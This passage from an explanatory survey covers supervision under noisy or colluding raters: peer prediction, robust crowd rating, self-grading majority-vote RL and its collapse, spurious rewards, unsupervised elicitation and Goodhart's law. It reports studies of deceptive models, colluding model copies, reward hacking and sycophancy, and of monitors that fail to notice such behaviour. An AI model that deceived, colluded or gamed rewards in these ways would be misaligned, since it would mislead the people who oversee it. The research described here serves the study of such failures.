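Adding a second honest person, who is right 80 per cent of the time, would show that some raters share mistakes, but not which ones. The two people agree on 74 per cent of questions, but they would agree on only 51 per cent if the bots were perfect and all errors were independent. Two explanations fit every answer in the data. The two bots may be copying each other, or the bots may be perfect and the two people may make the same mistakes because they read the same unreliable website.

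Raters can cause this trouble without conspiring. For example, votes among a model's own answers can repeat that model's mistakes. The number of independent opinions is what matters, and it may be far smaller than the number of votes.

The same limit applies to repeated readings of a reward, from which Wang, Liu and Li estimate the error rates for their correction. Their method takes the most common reading for each action in each situation as the true reward. If an action earns 1 in seven readings and 0 in three, the learner assumes that the reward is 1 and counts three errors. It pools these counts in a confusion matrix C, a table whose entries give the probability that each true reward level produces each observed level. The corrected rewards are then

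R̂ = C⁻¹R

where R lists the true reward levels and C⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix. The learner updates C as more readings arrive. Wang, Liu and Li compare this with methods for combining crowd labels, including Dawid and Skene's.

On five Atari games, the correction raised the average score of PPO, a widely used training algorithm, by 84.6 per cent when 10 per cent of rewards were wrong and by 80.8 per cent when 30 per cent were. In some cases the corrected agents beat agents trained on the true rewards. Wang, Liu and Li suspect that the leftover noise made the agents explore more. But the errors in these tests were random, whereas the house robot's readings in the shower would all agree, so the method would count no errors there.

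### Paying raters for informative answers

Combining ratings cleverly does not give a bored rater a reason to look at the question. Paying raters when they agree with each other is one way to motivate them, but it discourages unusual reports. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give the example of a buyer who has a bad experience with an eBay seller whose record is excellent. The buyer still expects the next customer to be satisfied, and so will hide the bad experience if paid only for matching that customer's rating.

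Peer prediction pays a rater according to how well her report predicts another rater's. She reports only her own experience, and the organiser uses her report to forecast the other rater's. The organiser then pays her the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other rater's actual report.

In their example, half of all products are good. A good product satisfies a customer 85 per cent of the time and a bad one 45 per cent. A dissatisfied rater should expect a 54 per cent chance that the next rater will be satisfied, so under plain matching she would do better to claim that she was satisfied too. Under peer prediction, an honest report produces a forecast of 54 per cent, which matches her belief, while a false report produces one of 71 per cent, which is too high. Her expected score is −0.69 if she is honest and −0.75 if she lies. The organiser can add a constant so that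 nobody loses money, and multiply the scores to make the effort worthwhile.

The organiser has to know the probabilities in the example beforehand. The Bayesian truth serum (Prelec, 2004, *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*) removes this requirement by asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It gives high scores to answers that are more common than people collectively predicted. Suppose 30 per cent of users say a reply offended them, but users predicted on average that 20 per cent would. Answering "offended" then scores about ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, while "not offended" scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. An offended user has a reason to be truthful even when she thinks she is in the minority. She takes her own reaction as evidence that others felt the same, so she expects the crowd to underestimate how many did.

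All of this assumes that other people answer honestly. If every rater in Miller and colleagues' example claims to be satisfied without trying the product, each earns ln 0.71, or −0.34, which is more than the −0.63 that honest raters earn on average. A rater who honestly reports dissatisfaction when everyone else claims to be satisfied earns −0.62, so nobody gains by being the only honest one. A researcher commenting on the blog post *pluralistic ignorance and bayesian truth serum* (2010) argues that this kind of coordination can hold under any scheme that scores people only against each other's reports, including the truth serum.

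Raters who are paid for agreeing might all end up giving the same grade without planning to. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) analyses raters who form a detailed impression of, say, an essay, but grade it only "high" or "low" and earn money for matching each other. Each rater sets a threshold for "high" and adjusts it to match the others more often. Unless the threshold is perfectly balanced, it keeps drifting until everyone gives every essay the same grade.

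Researchers have found partial remedies. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) modifies peer prediction for a symmetric setting with two possible signals, so that raters earn more by reporting honestly than they would under any other stable pattern of reports. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies a method that gives two raters a point each for agreeing about the same item but subtracts a point if a rater's report matches what the other said about the previous item. Raters who always claim to be satisfied then earn 1 − 1 = 0. With Miller and colleagues' numbers, honest raters agree 62.5 per cent of the time on the same product and 54.5 per cent of the time on different ones, so they earn 0.08 points on average.

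But raters can earn even more by coordinating on something irrelevant. If they all report "satisfied" whenever the product's name has an even number of letters, they always agree about the same product and agree about half the time on different ones, so they earn 0.5. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth: Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse* (2016) similarly proves that, under several payment schemes, if nobody checks any answers against the truth, all the raters can earn more by reporting a low-quality signal they share than a high-quality but noisy one, even when careful work takes no extra effort.

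Language models can take the raters' place. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have several models answer a question and use another model, the expert, to score them. An answer A earns

log P(B given A) − log P(B)

where B is another model's answer and P is the probability that the expert assigns to it. An answer scores well if seeing it helps the expert predict what the others wrote. The expert can be small, because it only has to predict text and never has to decide which answer is correct.

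To test this, Qiu and colleagues first trained the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores on 37,079 questions, without using the correct answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well. In a separate evaluation, direct judges did worse than random guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

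These results show that a weak model can help catch a stronger one that acts alone when it deceives, but Qiu and colleagues say their theorems do not cover models that collude. Copies of one model resemble the two bots even when none of them tries to deceive, because a shared mistake helps the expert predict their answers just as well as a fact would.

### A few trusted ratings among many hostile ones

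Trusted data, a small set of judgements known to be sound, can show which raters are reliable when agreement between them can't. In the case of the two people and the two bots, a developer could carefully answer 20 of the questions and compare each rater's answers with those. The better of the two people would match about 18 of them, and each bot about 12.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) develops this idea for data that are mostly false. It assumes that only a fraction α of the data is genuine and that an adversary may have chosen the rest. If α is one half, the false half could be an exact copy of the genuine half shifted to one side, and nobody could tell which was which. The algorithm therefore returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. This is possible because false data must look different from the genuine data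 to do much harm, and the algorithm can then separate the two.

A few trusted data points are then enough to pick an answer from the list. The number required grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so a list of 1,000 answers needs only about three times as many trusted points as a list of ten. But the final answer can be no better than the best one on the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced only rough lists, so the answer picked with trusted data still had a large error, and studies how to make the lists more accurate.

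In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016), Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar apply the same reasoning to crowds of raters. A manager wants to find the best items in a large collection, such as the best replies in a chatbot's logs. An unknown fraction α of the raters, possibly well under half, is reliable. The others may be careless, or trolls who collude and know exactly how the reliable raters behave.

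Each rater sees only a few items, and most pairs of raters have none in common. To make the raters comparable, the algorithm arranges the ratings in a table with a row for each rater and fills in the gaps with the simplest pattern that fits. Reliable raters broadly agree about which items are best, so their rows come out nearly identical. The trolls may form groups of their own, but at most 1/α separate groups can be as large as the reliable one. The manager rates a few random items and keeps the rows that match those ratings best.

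The algorithm also limits how many items each rater can count among the best. Without that limit, a spammer who gave top marks to a random half of the collection would have more influence than an honest rater who praised only a tenth of it.

The manager still has to rate some items personally if fewer than half the raters are reliable. The trolls could copy the reliable raters' behaviour exactly but shuffle the items, praising bad replies with the same consistency and rate of small disagreements, and then only a judgement from outside the crowd could tell the two groups apart.

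The number of ratings each person must give doesn't depend on how many raters there are. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the manager has to rate 1/(βε²) items and each rater 1/(βα³ε⁴), where α is the fraction of raters who are reliable, β is the fraction of items the manager wants to keep and ε is the acceptable loss in average quality. If 40 per cent of the raters are reliable and the manager wants the best half of the items with a loss of at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the formulas give 50 ratings for the manager and about 20,000 for each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the figure for raters is probably higher than it needs to be, while the manager's is close to the minimum. The theorem proves that the task is possible, but the method is impractical because few volunteers would rate 20,000 replies.

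Raters can count as reliable even if they match the manager's verdict only 60 per cent of the time. Some can be harsher than others, as long as they rank the items in roughly the same order. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) proves a related result for learning a simple classification rule when most of the crowd is adversarial. That result holds even if the honest minority's error rate varies from question to question.

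Steinhardt and colleagues require the reliable raters to err independently and to prefer, on average, what the manager prefers. Raters who all enjoy flattery would fail the second condition if the manager wanted accurate answers. If no raters met that condition, the manager's ratings could still pick out the best group available, but that group might be choosing the most flattering replies.

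## Models that grade their own answers

A developer who has thousands of maths problems but no answers, and no money for raters, can use the model itself to grade its answers. The model answers each problem several times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct. Because all the answers come from the same model, they may repeat the same mistakes. Even so, training this way often raises accuracy almost as much as training on an answer key. Researchers disagree about why this works and how long the improvement lasts.

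### Votes and confidence as rewards

Models usually learn mathematics through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a reply earns 1 if its final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. The majority-vote method replaces the known solution with the model's own favourite. The model writes N replies to a prompt x, and a reply y earns

r(x, y) = 1 if y ends in the commonest final answer among the N replies, otherwise 0

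Suppose nine of 16 replies end in 42, four end in 36 and the other three each give a different answer. The nine get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training algorithm, then subtracts the group's average reward, 0.56, from each reply's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, 0.50. Replies ending in 42 score 0.88, so training makes them more likely. The others score −1.13 and become less likely, even if 36 is the right answer.

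Confidence rewards do without the vote. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability, so a program can reward the replies that the model itself rates as probable. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compare several such rewards. For a reply of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, two of them are

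probability: r = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

average log-probability: r = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

Some methods reward a model for giving high probability to the tokens in its own reply. Multiplying the token probabilities favours short replies. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token reply scores 0.35 and a hundred-token reply scores 0.00003. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities gives both replies a score of −0.105. Other methods reward the model for concentrating its probability on few tokens at each step, whichever token it then picks.

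*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) collects earlier results that compared training on votes with training on true answers. Apart from one method that trained on the test questions, training on votes produced between 55 and 100 per cent of the gain from true answers.

### Gains that rise and then collapse

He and colleagues argue that all these rewards do the same thing, which is to sharpen the preferences a model already has. Their theorem considers a single problem. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. The reward r is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for every other, so by the exact solution of the RLHF objective, a full round of training changes p to

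p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β at 1, the majority answer's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.64 after one round, then to 0.83, 0.93 and 0.97. The theorem assumes that the majority answer stays the same from round to round and that each step makes it more probable. Under those assumptions, the model converges to always giving the answer it favoured at the start. If each round takes a full step, the probability of any other answer is eventually multiplied by about e^(−1/β) per round. Real training takes only a partial step per round, so it converges more slowly.

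The formula does not include the correct answer. A model that is right 40 per cent of the time becomes reliably right if its errors are scattered over many different answers, while a model whose most common answer is wrong becomes reliably wrong.

To test this over many problems, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 17,000 maths problems. Early on, training on majority votes matched or beat training on true answers on three sets of competition problems. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of replies for five different rewards, and performance eventually declined in nearly every setting. Even with the most stable combination they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

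The rewards failed in different ways. Models trained with the probability formula wrote very brief answers, as expected from its arithmetic. Those trained with rewards based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, wrote repetitive text, because a phrase becomes easy to predict after a model has written it several times. Majority voting degraded more slowly. It depends only on the final answer, so a reply can't score higher by being short or repetitive.

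The timing of the collapse also depended on the model. When trained on votes, the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B had almost no correct rewards left by step 200, and the base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had almost none by step 40. Versions of both that had already learned from worked examples lasted longer. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training on true answers, so He and colleagues propose a short run on votes as a test for choosing a model. They say the test needs no answer key, but they define the collapse as the step at which fewer than 1 per cent of rewards match the true ones, and measuring that requires true answers.

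Small datasets were an exception. When He and colleagues trained the Qwen3 model for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, it remained stable on sets of 32 and 128 but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. They repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, and the model never collapsed on the 32-problem set but always did on the 512-problem set. They argue that a model can memorise 32 answers through small, local changes. After 600 steps on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems. This stability on small sets makes votes reasonably safe for test-time training, in which a model practises on the questions it has to answer.

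They then chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After about 100 steps, none of the votes matched the true answer. Accuracy on two other sets of competition problems still went up. The theorem can't account for this, because it treats each problem separately.

### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Wilson and colleagues saw the same effect in their own training run. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 steps of training on votes, it was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. Only three of the other 68 went from right to wrong. The model had not trained on these problems, so something it learned elsewhere must have carried over.

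Training changes a model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. For each problem in a batch, the algorithm computes a gradient, which is a list of small changes to those numbers. It then adds the gradients together and applies the total. Wilson and colleagues found that in batches of 64 or more problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore barely affects its own problem. Wrong votes do serious harm only if those on many problems push the parameters in the same direction.

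Suppose 100 wrong votes each add an error one unit long. The errors add up to 100 units if they all point the same way, but if their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 10 units, the square root of 100. The gradients from true answers share a direction, so their sum grows roughly in proportion to the number of problems once the batch is large enough.

Wilson and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let ε be the fraction of problems with a wrong vote and B the number of problems in the batch. Let ρₑ be the average alignment between the errors on two different problems, and ρ_g the average alignment between two correct gradients. If errors and correct gradients are about the same length, the size R of the sideways error, as a fraction of the correct update, is given by

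R² = ε · (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

They measured a ρ_g of about 0.022 for one model on problems where its majority answer was right. Suppose half the votes are wrong. If the errors share no direction, R is 0.28 for a batch of 256 problems and 0.09 for a batch of 2,560. If the errors are as well aligned as the correct gradients, R is 0.54 for the smaller batch and 0.50 for the larger, and no batch size can bring it below 0.50.

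To test this, they compared updates from different rewards with the update from true answers, using the same replies each time. They measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they oppose each other. Even two updates from true answers differ if they come from different problems, so they corrected for that variation, which can push the figure slightly above 1 by chance. For five Qwen and Llama models, the corrected cosine between updates from votes and updates from true answers was between 0.997 and 1.013.

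In the most telling comparison, which used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Wilson and colleagues flipped some of the true labels, either at random or by length. The length rule marked the longest correct replies as wrong and the shortest incorrect replies as right.

| Reward | Wrong labels | Alignment with true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20% | 1.01 |
| Length-rule flips | 20% | 0.29 |
| Random flips | 31% | 1.04 |
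| Length-rule flips | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Reply length alone | not applicable | −0.42 |

Random flips only shorten the update, by the same factor of 1 − 2ε as with the customs official's labels. The same number of errors from the length rule ruined the update, and at an error rate of 31 per cent the model would have moved away from the correct direction. The errors in the majority vote were like the random flips. Wilson and colleagues found them no better aligned with each other than updates from an uninformative reward.

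These are measurements of single updates. Their training runs used one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and lasted 26 steps. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, they sampled 64 answers per problem and checked whether the most common one was correct. By step 20, this majority accuracy had risen from 0.747 to 0.772 with votes and to 0.845 with true answers, so training on votes produced about a quarter of the gain. The accuracy of a single answer rose almost as much with votes (0.237) as with true answers (0.262). Sharpening would produce roughly this pattern, since it makes a model give its most common answer more often without necessarily changing which answer that is.

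### How far the two papers conflict

Most of the results are compatible. Wilson and colleagues' runs lasted only 26 steps, which may have been too short for a collapse. In a test He and colleagues designed to cause collapse quickly, three of seven models collapsed by step 22, but the other four lasted more than 100 steps. Both groups found that true answers gave better results than votes in the end, and that wrong votes on some problems can help with others. He and colleagues' theorem covers repeated voting on one problem in isolation, while Wilson and colleagues describe how a batch of votes affects a shared set of parameters.

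Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail when a model returns to the same problems until the errors accumulate, so they recommend fresh and varied problems. Results from He and colleagues conflict with this advice. With 32 problems in each batch, training on their smallest set ran for 600 passes without a collapse, while training on their largest set collapsed within little more than one pass, too soon for repetition to have been the cause.

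Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested directly whether wrong votes do harm in longer runs. They trained three Qwen3 models on true answers, on votes, and on votes with the wrong ones removed. The models trained on all the votes improved and then got rapidly worse. Removing the wrong votes kept performance stable, so the wrong votes had not cancelled out. The votes had been getting less accurate for some time before performance declined.

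Errors that cancel within one update may still add up over hundreds of updates, because each update changes the model that produces the next votes. Wilson and colleagues saw a faint sign of this over nine steps, when the errors accumulated slightly faster than they would have in a random walk. Nine steps are too few to show whether the same process causes the collapse, but their claim that wrong votes are harmless can be relied on only for individual updates and short runs.

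### Buying a few true answers

If wrong votes cause the collapse, a developer could pay an expert to correct some of them. Choosing which ones is difficult. Wang and colleagues measure the value of a correction by how much it would change the training signal. A is the list of scores that GRPO would give a group of replies if it knew the true answer, and Ã is the list it gives them using the vote. The gap is the distance between the two lists:

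s = ‖A − Ã‖

Suppose five of eight replies end in 36 and three end in 42. Under the vote, each of the five scores 0.77 and each of the three scores −1.29. If 42 is correct, the true scores are −0.77 for the five and 1.29 for the three, and the gap between the voted and true scores is 5.7. If neither answer is correct, all eight replies should get the same reward, so their true scores are zero and the gap is 2.8. Paying for the correct answer does more good in the first case, because the model already produces that answer sometimes and training can build on it.

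The gap can't be calculated until the answer has been bought, so Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, trains two small classifiers to predict the gap from features such as the spread of answers, reply length and the model's internal state. It keeps the votes that look reliable, buys answers for the problems with the largest predicted gaps, and discards the rest.

They allowed each method to buy answers for 20 per cent of the problems. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, Qwen3-8B-Base scored as follows:

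| Training signal | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 25.4 |
| Votes only | 36.5 |
| Votes, with 20% true answers chosen at random | 35.5 |
| Votes, with 20% true answers chosen by actual gap | 39.5 |
| CARE, with 20% true answers | 43.6 |
| All true answers | 44.6 |

Obtaining true answers for randomly chosen problems was no better than obtaining none, because the wrong votes remained on the other problems. CARE even beat choosing problems by the actual gap, which is possible because it also discards suspicious votes. Discarding them seems to account for a good part of its success, since the simpler methods also improved when Wang and colleagues dropped all the votes and trained only on the true answers. On the smallest model, CARE needed true answers for 40 per cent of the problems to match full supervision.

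### Rewards unrelated to correctness

The success of self-grading is less convincing because worse rewards can also raise accuracy. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards that had little or nothing to do with the right answer. One gave each reply a reward of 1 on a coin toss, another rewarded only replies that matched a known wrong answer, and a third rewarded any reply that put its answer in a box. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 49.4 per cent with every one of them.

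| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| True answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Known wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Boxed answer, right or wrong | 13.8 |

The meaningless rewards rarely helped Llama models or OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a competition whose questions are newer than the models' training data, rewarding true answers worked clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

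Part of the explanation may be that the Qwen model often reasons by writing Python code, even though it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time when they contained code and 28.0 per cent when they didn't. Training on spurious rewards raised the share of answers containing code from 65 per cent to over 90 per cent.

A random reward contains no information about code, so something else must favour code. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a safety limit in GRPO on how much one update can raise a token's probability. A typical limit is 20 per cent. A token with a probability of 0.02 can therefore rise only to 0.024, and a lucky reward soon takes it there. For a token at 0.90, the limit would be 1.08, which never applies because a probability can't exceed 1. Random rewards push every token up and down equally often, but clipping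 cuts off more of the upward pushes on rare tokens, so the model's common habits become more likely.

Other researchers suspect contamination, meaning that the benchmark's problems were in the model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60 per cent of the text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8 per cent. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers inside the model and claims that spurious rewards activate memorised answers through them.

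Neither explanation has settled the question. *Checking the Checkers* also cites researchers who argue that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that strong models outside the Qwen family can benefit from random rewards too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews experiments in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

Whatever the cause, a Qwen model's improvement on MATH-500 is weak evidence that a reward contains useful information. This problem affects much of the research on self-grading, including the training runs of Wilson and colleagues. Their gradient comparisons are less affected, because they include Llama models and don't depend on test scores. They also cite an earlier experiment in which training on votes raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from about 53 to 58.5 per cent, almost as much as training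 on true answers did. Contamination is a less likely explanation for that gain.

### Rewards from a second model

A model that grades itself can only reinforce what it already finds likely. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, take the confidence score from a different model, called the verifier. If q is the probability that the verifier gives to a token after reading the prompt and the reply so far, the reward for that token is

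r = ln q

A token to which the verifier assigns a probability of 0.8 scores −0.22, and one to which it assigns a probability of 0.05 scores −3.0. The verifier needs no further training and does not output a judgment of the reply. This method also works for open-ended requests, where final answers can't be counted.

Gorbett and Shirazi trained six small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using a larger model from Google's Gemma family as the verifier. Two other language models then compared the small models' replies to 805 prompts from before and after training. The trained versions won between 52.5 and 71.4 per cent of the comparisons, counting ties as half. Against a version of OLMo trained on preference labels, the new method won 44 per cent, so it lost more often than it won. Gorbett and Shirazi describe this result as a match.

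Shao and colleagues' results prompted them to try a verifier with random parameters as well. Training Qwen2.5-0.5B on its meaningless scores still produced a win rate of 55.8 per cent over the starting model. Using the model as its own verifier gave 63.0 per cent, and the best verifier from another family gave 70.0 per cent. So the second model does help, but part of the improvement would have happened even if the scores carried no information.

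Unlike in peer prediction, the reward measures how predictable the reply itself is, so a cliché or a popular misconception would score well. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that long training might pull a model towards the verifier's style. They didn't see this happen, but they didn't test long runs.

### Labels that fit together

Instead of grading one reply at a time, a model can label a whole collection of examples so that the labels make sense together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their version internal coherence maximisation. They start with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no training in following instructions or pleasing users. They score a set of labels D by

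U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

Here yᵢ is the label on example xᵢ, P is the probability the model gives that label after reading the others, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is high when each label is easy to guess from the rest. Labelling everything "true" could also make the labels easy to guess, and the count of contradictions discourages that. It is a contradiction to label two different answers to the same maths problem as correct, or to label A as better than B and also B as better than A.

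Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests. The labels false, true, false, true are consistent, but so are their opposites. The two square roots in the calculation of raters' accuracies create the same ambiguity. Here the model resolves it because what it has learned about the word "harmless" makes the first set of labels more probable.

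Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long. The algorithm starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that looks most probable given the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and, early in the search, sometimes keeps ones that lower it, which helps it recover from a bad start. Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

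The experiments tested Llama models on four kinds of judgement: whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct (GSM8K), whether an answer is true when the question invites misconceptions (TruthfulQA), which of two replies is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca), and which of two blog posts a man wrote.

| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with outside labels |
|---|---|---|
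| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (human raters) |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (answer key) |

On the last task, human annotators were right only 60 per cent of the time, so the method elicited an ability that people could not have taught by labelling examples. The win on Alpaca is less impressive than it looks, because some of the difference may come from noise in single human judgements. The training data had one human label per example, while the test used a majority of four.

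Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model without human preference labels, for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. When scored by a reward model from the company's production system, the assistant did about as well on average as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

To check whether the models would have done well with any labels of similar accuracy, Wen and colleagues made sets of labels with the same number of errors placed at random. These worked less well. Wilson and colleagues had found random errors the most benign, but here the labelled examples were put in the model's prompt, which had room for only 160 of the Alpaca examples, so random errors had less chance to cancel out. Wen and colleagues suspect that the model's own labels did better because even the mistakes agreed with its understanding of the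 task.

The method fails when the model has no such understanding. Wen and colleagues imagined a judge who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They generated pairs of poems in which only one used the word and asked the model to label the better poem. Its labels were no more accurate than guesses. Coherence could not have revealed the preference, because nothing in the poems or the model's knowledge of poetry indicated it. Designers still have to tell the model about any unusual preference they want it to follow.

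### When truth is not the most obvious pattern

Truth is only one of many patterns that can make a set of labels coherent. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets in which another pattern was easier to find. Instead of internal coherence maximisation, they tested a related method that takes less compute and that earlier work had found about equally accurate. In this method, a model labels examples, reads its own labels and then labels the examples again. They also tested probes, which are simple formulas meant to extract "true" or "false" from a model's internal activity.

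In one experiment, each maths problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the size of the drop depends on how prominent the distraction is to the model. If so, sycophancy is an especially awkward distraction, because users often state opinions that a reply can agree with.

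Another dataset contained political statements that fact-checkers had rated. When prompted to identify the accurate statements, almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When prompted to identify political leaning, the same methods produced labels that matched it. A developer who saw only the second result would conclude that the prompt determines what the methods label.

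Uneven data caused further problems. Most computer commands are harmless, so a collection of unlabelled commands may contain few or no malicious ones. When at least 99 per cent of the training commands were safe, only one method separated safe commands from malicious ones well, and it worked only with the larger of the two models tested. That method had learned from true labels on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, so the balance of the commands didn't affect it. The methods' scores were also overconfident. Scores for political opinions, which have no correct label, were about as confident as those for maths.

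Canavan and colleagues tried combining many probes and adding labelled examples from easy tasks. Both helped on some datasets, but neither was reliable. The researchers could measure this only because they had the correct labels for every test. A company using one of these methods to look for illegal behaviour by an AI system that people couldn't recognise themselves would have no such labels. If its classifier had learned to detect the wrong thing, the company might not find out until the behaviour had caused harm.

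## What happens when an imperfect score is optimised

Developers often train on a score even when they can't tell what it measures. The harm this does depends on the optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training or selection favours high-scoring outputs. Light pressure towards a flawed score usually improves a chatbot, but strong pressure can leave it worse than it was before training.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when someone tries to use it to control events. This is now called Goodhart's law, and it is better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

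### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that people tend to lump together under the law.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary noise. An answer with a very high score is probably good, but it probably also benefited from a lucky error. If a company tests fifty versions of its chatbot on a few hundred ratings each and launches the winner, it should expect that version to score lower with the public than in the trial. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most basic variant, and it affects every inexact measure.

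In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes behaviour outside the range where the measure worked. Raters who compare answers of 50 to 300 words may prefer the longer ones because they contain more information. A reward model trained on those choices learns to score longer answers higher, and a chatbot trained on those scores writes 2,000 words in reply to a simple question.

Causal Goodhart happens when a developer optimises for a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. For example, a chatbot's well-researched answers tend to include links to sources. If the developer rewards links, the chatbot adds them to badly researched answers too, and links stop being a sign of research.

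Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the possibly untrue story that British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A coding chatbot that earns a reward for every bug it fixes could learn to write buggy code and fix the bugs later.

These categories aren't clear-cut. The 2,000-word answer is a case of extremal Goodhart if length helps up to a point, and of causal Goodhart if length merely accompanied good content. The blog post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the original law doesn't seem to have been about regression. Still, the distinction between regressional and extremal Goodhart matters in practice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because someone who knows how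 noisy a score is can discount it accordingly. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

### One bad answer in a thousand

Suppose a chatbot writes several answers to a question and a program shows the user the one with the highest score. An ordinary answer has a true value drawn from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). Its score is that value plus an independent error from the same distribution. One answer in 1,000 is an exploit, which scores 10 but has a true value of −5.

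Without exploits, the calculation is short. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54. Scores are more spread out than that, with a standard deviation of √2, so the top score of ten averages 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18. The share of a high score that reflects true value is, on average,

variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error) = 1 / (1 + 1) = one half

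The winning answer is therefore worth 1.09 on average. The other half of its score is luck.

An exploit wins whenever one appears, because an ordinary answer practically never scores 10. The chance that none of n answers is an exploit is 0.999ⁿ, which is 0.905 for 100 answers. The expected true value with 100 answers is then

0.905 × 1.77 + 0.095 × (−5) = 1.13

| Answers to choose from | Average top score | Value if no exploit appears | Chance of an exploit | Expected true value |
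|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.25 | 1.09 | 1.0% | 1.03 |
| 100 | 4.16 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 1.13 |
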